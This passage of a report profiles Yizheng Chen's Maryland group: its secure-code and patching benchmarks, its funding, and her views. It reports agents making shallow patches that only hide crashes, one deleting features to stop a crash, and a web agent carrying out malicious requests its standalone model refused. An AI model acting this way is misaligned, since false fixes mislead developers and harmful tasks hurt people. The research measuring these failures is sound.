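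1. Chose a repair that changed only one function, following PrimeVul's labelling rule.
2. Removed the smallest block of code that contained the repair. If that block was only a security check, they removed some neighbouring code too, so that the gap would not give away the answer.
3. Had GPT-4o draft a description of what the missing code does, then edited out any hints about security.
4. Renamed a variable, to make it harder for a model to repeat code it had memorized.
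5. Confirmed that the input from OSS-Fuzz crashed the original program but not the repaired one, and that at least one of the developers' own tests ran the function.

The model or agent fills the gap, and the graders compile the whole project. The new code counts as correct if it passes every developer test that the repaired version passes, and as secure if the input from OSS-Fuzz no longer crashes the program. Running a known attack avoids the errors of static analysers.

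The team tested 29 models on their own, giving each the five most relevant functions from the project. They also tested 15 code agents, which combine a model with software that lets it explore files, run tools and revise its work. Among the models tested on their own, GPT-5 did best, with a secure-pass@1 of 39.3%. The best agent, OpenAI's o3 running in the OpenHands software, reached 53.5%.

| Setup | pass@1 | Passed the security test | secure-pass@1 |
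|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 54.1% | 61.3% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 79.6% | 66.0% | 51.3% |
| o3 alone | 47.5% | 51.9% | 32.4% |
| o3 in OpenHands | 76.4% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 52.2% | 46.2% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 74.5% | 66.7% | 50.3% |

OpenHands improved GPT-5's correctness by 25.5 points but its security by only 4.7. Shen and colleagues concluded that agents seem to prioritize working code over secure code. GPT-5 is an extreme case, however, and the average gain across all 15 agents was 18.3 points in correctness and 14.5 in security.

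The best agent's code did not compile in 27 tasks, most often because it used variables or other names that did not exist in the project. In about 23% of tasks the code worked but failed the security test, usually because a check was missing. In the spelling checker hunspell, for example, the developers' fix checks that a position lies within a word before reading the letter there. The agent could see how the program used that position, but left out the check. In other tasks it added an incorrect check or reserved too little memory.

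The standard prompt in SecRepoBench does not mention security. Chen reported in her lecture that adding a reminder about security policy raised secure-pass@1 by an average of 1.6 points. The four models she listed with this result date from 2024. The same kind of reminder added 19.0 points on SecCodePLT, another group's benchmark of much shorter tasks. A general warning may help less when the model must first identify which value in a large, unfamiliar project needs checking.

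### MT-Sec

Developers also tend to build programs through a series of requests. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, tested the effect with MT-Sec. They took 792 single-request tasks from SecCodePLT and BaxBench, a benchmark of web server programs. GPT-4o turned each one into three conversations of three requests, making 2,376 in all:

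- In expansion, the user adds features. The first request might be for a function that runs a system command, the next for one that accepts an argument with the command, and the last for one that accepts any number of arguments.
- In editing, the user changes the instructions, for example by asking for one fixed command and later for any command the user types.
- In refactoring, the user asks the model to reorganise the code without changing what it does.

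Each conversation ends with the same goal as the original task, so the original tests still apply. Three security experts checked the conversations, and the team rewrote those that had lost necessary information or did not fit their type.

The table shows the share of tasks on which the final code was both correct and secure, for some of the 32 models and three agents tested.

| System | Single request | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring | Average of the three |
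|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9% | 30.8% | 41.7% | 47.7% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 34.9% | 40.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5 in Aider | 53.0% | 25.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 52.5% | 27.2% | 35.1% | 40.3% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 25.5% | 36.8% | 39.5% | 33.9% |

Rawal and colleagues summarize the result as a drop of 20–27%, without specifying whether they mean percentage points or a relative decline. GPT-5's average fell by 11.7 points, a relative decline of 23%, and most leading models had relative declines of about 20% to 25%. Drops of 20 points or more occurred only on expansion tasks, and mainly for agents. The scores of some of the smallest models, which were low from the start, hardly changed.

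Roughly nine-tenths of GPT-5's 11.7-point decline came from code that no longer worked correctly. The share of its programs that were correct but insecure rose only from 10.9% to about 12.2%. MT-Sec is therefore stronger evidence that long conversations produce broken code than that they produce vulnerable code.

Models seem to do worse in expansion conversations because they have difficulty changing earlier code to meet new requirements. The length of the conversation does not explain the fall. When the team replaced the first two requests with unrelated tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58% on the SecCodePLT tasks, compared with 56.8% for a single request and 38.7% in expansion conversations.

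Advice about the relevant vulnerability recovered only part of the loss. Including it in the last request raised o4-mini's expansion score from 30.6% to 35.5%, still far below its 49.4% for a single request without advice. Repeating the advice in every request raised the score only to 32.3%. Some models wrote the correct protection early and then broke it when the advice was repeated.

Security declined more clearly when models wrote only the changes to a program, as many code editors require, instead of the whole program. In editing conversations on the SecCodePLT tasks, the share of o4-mini's code that was correct and secure fell from 48.1% to 37.7%, while the share that was correct but insecure rose from 14.5% to 19.2%.

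### Newer models and other benchmarks

SecRepoBench tests the code on only one known crashing input per task. The code might crash on a different input or contain another vulnerability, so the scores may overstate the share of secure code. The benchmark also excludes repairs that span several functions. MT-Sec tests only the final program in each conversation, although a developer might already have used an earlier, vulnerable version.

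The published results for both benchmarks cover models from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on newer models comes from other groups. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks, in which the agent writes the missing part of a function, a whole file, or a larger part of the project. The instructions never mention security.

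The six agents passed the function tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both correct and secure on only 25.1%. Wu and colleagues deliberately selected difficult vulnerabilities and included types that SecRepoBench does not cover, so these results do not mean that newer models are worse than the agents in SecRepoBench. Scores vary widely between benchmarks. In *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on defensive security tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass@1 of 67.1%.

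In Wu and colleagues' tests, results varied widely by type of vulnerability. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts were correct and secure when the danger was a memory error, the main kind of vulnerability in SecRepoBench, compared with 0.7% when the danger was revealing private information. A careful programmer routinely checks array positions, but deciding which data to withhold requires thinking about who will use the program and how someone might attack it.

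Reminders to write secure code also helped much more than in Chen's earlier results. Adding a one-sentence reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two of the other three agents tested gained 15.6 and 16.9 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only 1.1. Even with the reminder, the agents failed most tasks. The reason for the larger effect is unclear because the tasks, models and wording all differed from Chen's experiment.

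In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran the test of recent models that most resembles SecRepoBench. They also removed code around known memory errors in real C and C++ projects and had agents fill the gap. For each of 20 tasks, they prepared two versions of the project, one with secure code in similar places elsewhere in the project and the other with insecure code in those places.

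GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known vulnerability in 91.0% of attempts when the similar code was secure, and in 42.0% when it was insecure. The average gap across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points. The code only had to compile and withstand the known attack. No tests checked whether it functioned correctly, so these scores are not secure-pass@1.

The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. In a separate study, Patir and colleagues similarly found that models and agents did well on questions about secure coding but often failed to apply the same principles in the programs they wrote.

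## Her Maryland group, its funding and her public views, 2023 to 2026

Chen has been an assistant professor of computer science at Maryland since autumn 2023. She also has an appointment in UMIACS, the university's computing research institute, and is a core faculty member of the Maryland Cybersecurity Center.

### Students and collaborators

Chihao (Steven) Shen, a doctoral student Chen advises, has worked on most of the group's recent projects. He met her during an exchange programme at the University of Chicago and was in the first year of his doctorate in April 2026, according to the Maryland Cybersecurity Center's *Synthesizing Code and Chords* (2026). That month he presented SecRepoBench at a workshop in Rio de Janeiro. Connor Dilgren was first author of an earlier version in 2025.

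The table lists Chen's main co-authors on the group's work since 2025.

| Co-author | Institution | Work with Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Chihao Shen | Maryland | SecRepoBench, MT-Sec, Locus, PatchBench |
| Connor Dilgren, Purva Chiniya, Luke Griffith | Maryland | SecRepoBench |
| Ruchit Rawal, Tom Goldstein | Maryland | MT-Sec |
| Jeffrey Yang Fan Chiang | Maryland | MT-Sec, web agents |
| Jeffery Siyuan Tian, Aastha Mahajan | Maryland | MT-Sec, PatchBench |
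| Jiacheng Li, Yonghwi Kwon | Maryland | PatchBench |
| Seungjae Lee, Furong Huang, Jia-Bin Huang | Maryland | Web agents |
| Yu Ding | Google DeepMind | SecRepoBench |
| Jie Zhu, Kexin Pei | University of Chicago | Locus |
| Jiahao Yu | Northwestern University | Locus |
| Ziyang Li | Johns Hopkins University | Locus |

### Funding

The larger of Chen's two main grants came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended $1,721,079 over two years for a benchmark of language models' cybersecurity abilities. She had applied through a call for tests of AI agents on "consequential real-world tasks". Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and her later papers credit it under the new name.

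In 2025 she also won a CAREER award, which the US National Science Foundation gives to researchers early in their careers. It provides about $573,000 over five years. The University of Maryland's *Chen Receives NSF CAREER Award to Improve Security of AI Coding Tools* lists three aims:

- Develop benchmarks and measures for code LLMs, from basic exercises to large real projects.
- Create methods that help the models write code that is both secure and of high quality.
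- Find ways to teach the models safe coding practices without limiting their other abilities.

SecRepoBench, MT-Sec and PatchBench all acknowledge the award, and all three mainly serve the first aim.

The group also receives money from companies whose models it tests. SecRepoBench and MT-Sec both acknowledge gifts from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and MT-Sec also had support from Amazon, Capital One and DARPA. OpenAI's models scored highest in SecRepoBench, while Google's scored below both OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Outsiders can check the results because automatic tests decide the scores and the group has published its code and tasks, though the researchers still choose which tasks and settings to use.

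### PatchBench

In UMIACS's *Evaluating the Use of LLM Agents to Provide Better Software Security* (2024), Chen described plans for the Open Philanthropy project that went beyond a single benchmark. She wanted to test and build agents for the whole process of defence, from finding a vulnerability to analysing and patching it. The tasks had to be very difficult and absent from the models' training data, so that agents could not answer from memory.

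SecRepoBench, MT-Sec and PatchBench all credit the funder. The first two test how models write code, while PatchBench (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents repair it. The agents start with an input that crashes the program and a report of the crash, so the benchmark does not cover finding the vulnerability.

The study began with SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 repair tasks in C and C++. A repair passes if the program no longer crashes on one known input. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 97.3% of the tasks with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Shen and colleagues suspected that agents might be repeating repairs from their training data, or stopping the crash without removing its cause.

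To look for memorized repairs, they compared each agent's patch with the one the developers had written. Their measure, DiffBLEU, is a weighted sum of four similarity scores:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 B + 0.3 B_w + 0.2 M_ast + 0.2 M_df

B measures how many short sequences of tokens in the agent's patch also occur in the developers' patch. B_w does the same but gives programming keywords more weight. M_ast compares the structure of the code around the two patches, and M_df compares how data moves through it. The calculation ignores comments and keeps added lines separate from deleted ones. The team treated a patch scoring above 0.75 as memorized.

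By this measure, 22.0% of Codex's patches were memorized, compared with 8.3% when GPT-5.6 Sol worked without an agent. The averages across three model families were 25% with agents and 11% without. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents give models more context, which helps them recall old repairs. But an agent that can explore the project and run the program may also work out the same repair without recalling it, especially if there is one obvious solution. The companies do not publish their training data, so similarity alone cannot show whether a repair was recalled or worked out.

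The evidence for superficial repairs is more direct. One example is a bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Mruby passes up to 14 arguments (values given to a function) separately, but packs 15 or more into an array. Its compiler, which translates programs before they run, sometimes mistakenly left 15 arguments separate. Another part of mruby then treated a single value as an array and read memory it should not have.

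The developers fixed the mistake in the compiler, while the agent only added a check at the point of the crash. The check stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation elsewhere could still trigger the flaw. If the first argument was an array, the program could also treat it as the complete list and continue with the wrong values.

Codex often patched the functions that were running when the program crashed. In 92 SEC-bench tasks where the developers had fixed the problem elsewhere, 64% of Codex's patches still changed one of those functions.

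Shen and colleagues therefore built 213 harder tasks from 32 projects, covering 16 CWEs. For each task, they:

1. Chose a known vulnerability that the developers had fixed outside the functions running at the time of the crash.
2. Reversed the developers' fix in the newest version of the project where this was possible, which put the vulnerability back.
3. Rewrote the nearby code without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops, so that the old fix would no longer fit.
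4. Prepared a reference repair by hand. They dropped tasks in which the developers' fix had missed the cause, and removed any changes unrelated to the vulnerability.

To grade the repairs, the team used fuzzing to generate more inputs for each program. The agent's version must not crash on any input that triggers the original vulnerability. On harmless inputs, it must produce the same output as the reference version and cause no new memory errors. It must also pass every developer test that the reference version passes.

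The table gives results for eight of the 11 agents. A task counts as solved only if the repair passes both the security and the behaviour checks.

| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Passed security checks | Passed behaviour checks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
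| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

On average, the 11 agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%. The agents also ranked differently when judged only on stopping the original crash. GPT-5 stopped far more of these crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

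Codex's rejected patches most often failed because they added a narrow check near the crash, which other inputs could get around. Some agents removed useful features along with the flaw. Buttercup stopped a crash in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, by deleting all the code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck were the top three systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, but general-purpose agents outperformed them with the same models. Shen and colleagues attribute part of Atlantis's lower score to fixed procedures designed for older, weaker models. When the team raised the spending limit per task from $5 to $25, Codex's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

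Requiring the same output as the reference version could reject a valid repair that handles an input differently. The researchers examined the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that none had properly fixed the vulnerability. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check were still bad repairs that left part of the vulnerability's cause in place.

These scores do not measure how often agents can repair vulnerabilities in general, because the researchers chose cases where the crash was a poor guide to the cause. Developers using such an agent would also have no reference repair for comparison.

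### Web agents

Chen has also studied the security of agents themselves. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, asked why a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out when it controls a web browser. In their tests, a web agent followed 46.6% of malicious requests, while the standalone model followed none. They identified three features of the agent's design that contributed to the difference:

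- The software put the user's request into the system prompt, which normally contains the operator's general instructions.
- The agent chose its actions one step at a time, so it could lose sight of the harmful purpose of the whole task.
- The agent took in web pages and a record of its earlier actions, and could revise its approach as it went along.

Human reviewers rated the agent's behaviour on a five-level scale, because an agent may refuse a request at one point and still carry out part of it. Chiang and colleagues tested one agent framework, OpenHands, but expect the findings to apply to others with similar components. They also warn that tests on imitation websites may be misleading about how safe an agent is on real ones.

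### Public views

In September 2023 Chen told UMIACS that she wanted people and AI to work together on security problems, with security experts helping to keep AI models up to date and language models helping the experts. She also wanted to protect users from vulnerabilities in new AI products. The UMIACS article gave the example of plugins for chatbots such as ChatGPT, which could steal chat histories or personal information, or let someone run code on a user's computer. The article does not attribute this warning to her directly.

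By November 2024 she expected AI-generated security fixes to become the standard, but she told UMIACS that people would first need to be confident that the fixes were efficient, effective and trustworthy. She compared LLM agents to "robots inside the computer" because they can use tools, take actions and remember earlier work.

After winning the CAREER award, she described a future in which code LLMs analyse vulnerabilities and write secure programs much as human security experts do. In the University of Maryland's *Yizheng Chen Receives NSF CAREER Award to Advance Secure Code Generation Research*, she said safer coding assistants "could benefit millions of developers and many organizations".

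In her May 2026 lecture, Chen argued that patching is a form of code generation in which the model changes an existing program instead of writing a new one. She pointed out that people are slow to repair software. Developers had taken more than eight days to fix about 30% of the vulnerabilities in SecRepoBench, and more than 100 days to fix about 10%.

Her slides also quoted Team Atlanta, the makers of Atlantis, as saying that AI-written patches were "fairly close" to good ones and that models almost identified the root causes. But four months later, PatchBench found that many patches that stopped a crash had not fixed its cause.

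Chen suggested making coding assistants more secure through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding better results, and by having models write tests alongside their code. The slides give no details of either method. They end with questions about what permissions agents should have, whether agents might leak users' data, and how to deal with malicious plugins and with hidden instructions in the material agents read.

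Chen takes no position on AI governance or catastrophic risk in these interviews, the lecture or the papers from her group. The web-agent study deals with alignment only in the narrow sense of training models to refuse harmful requests. Open Philanthropy placed her grant in its programme on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", but that description comes from the funder.
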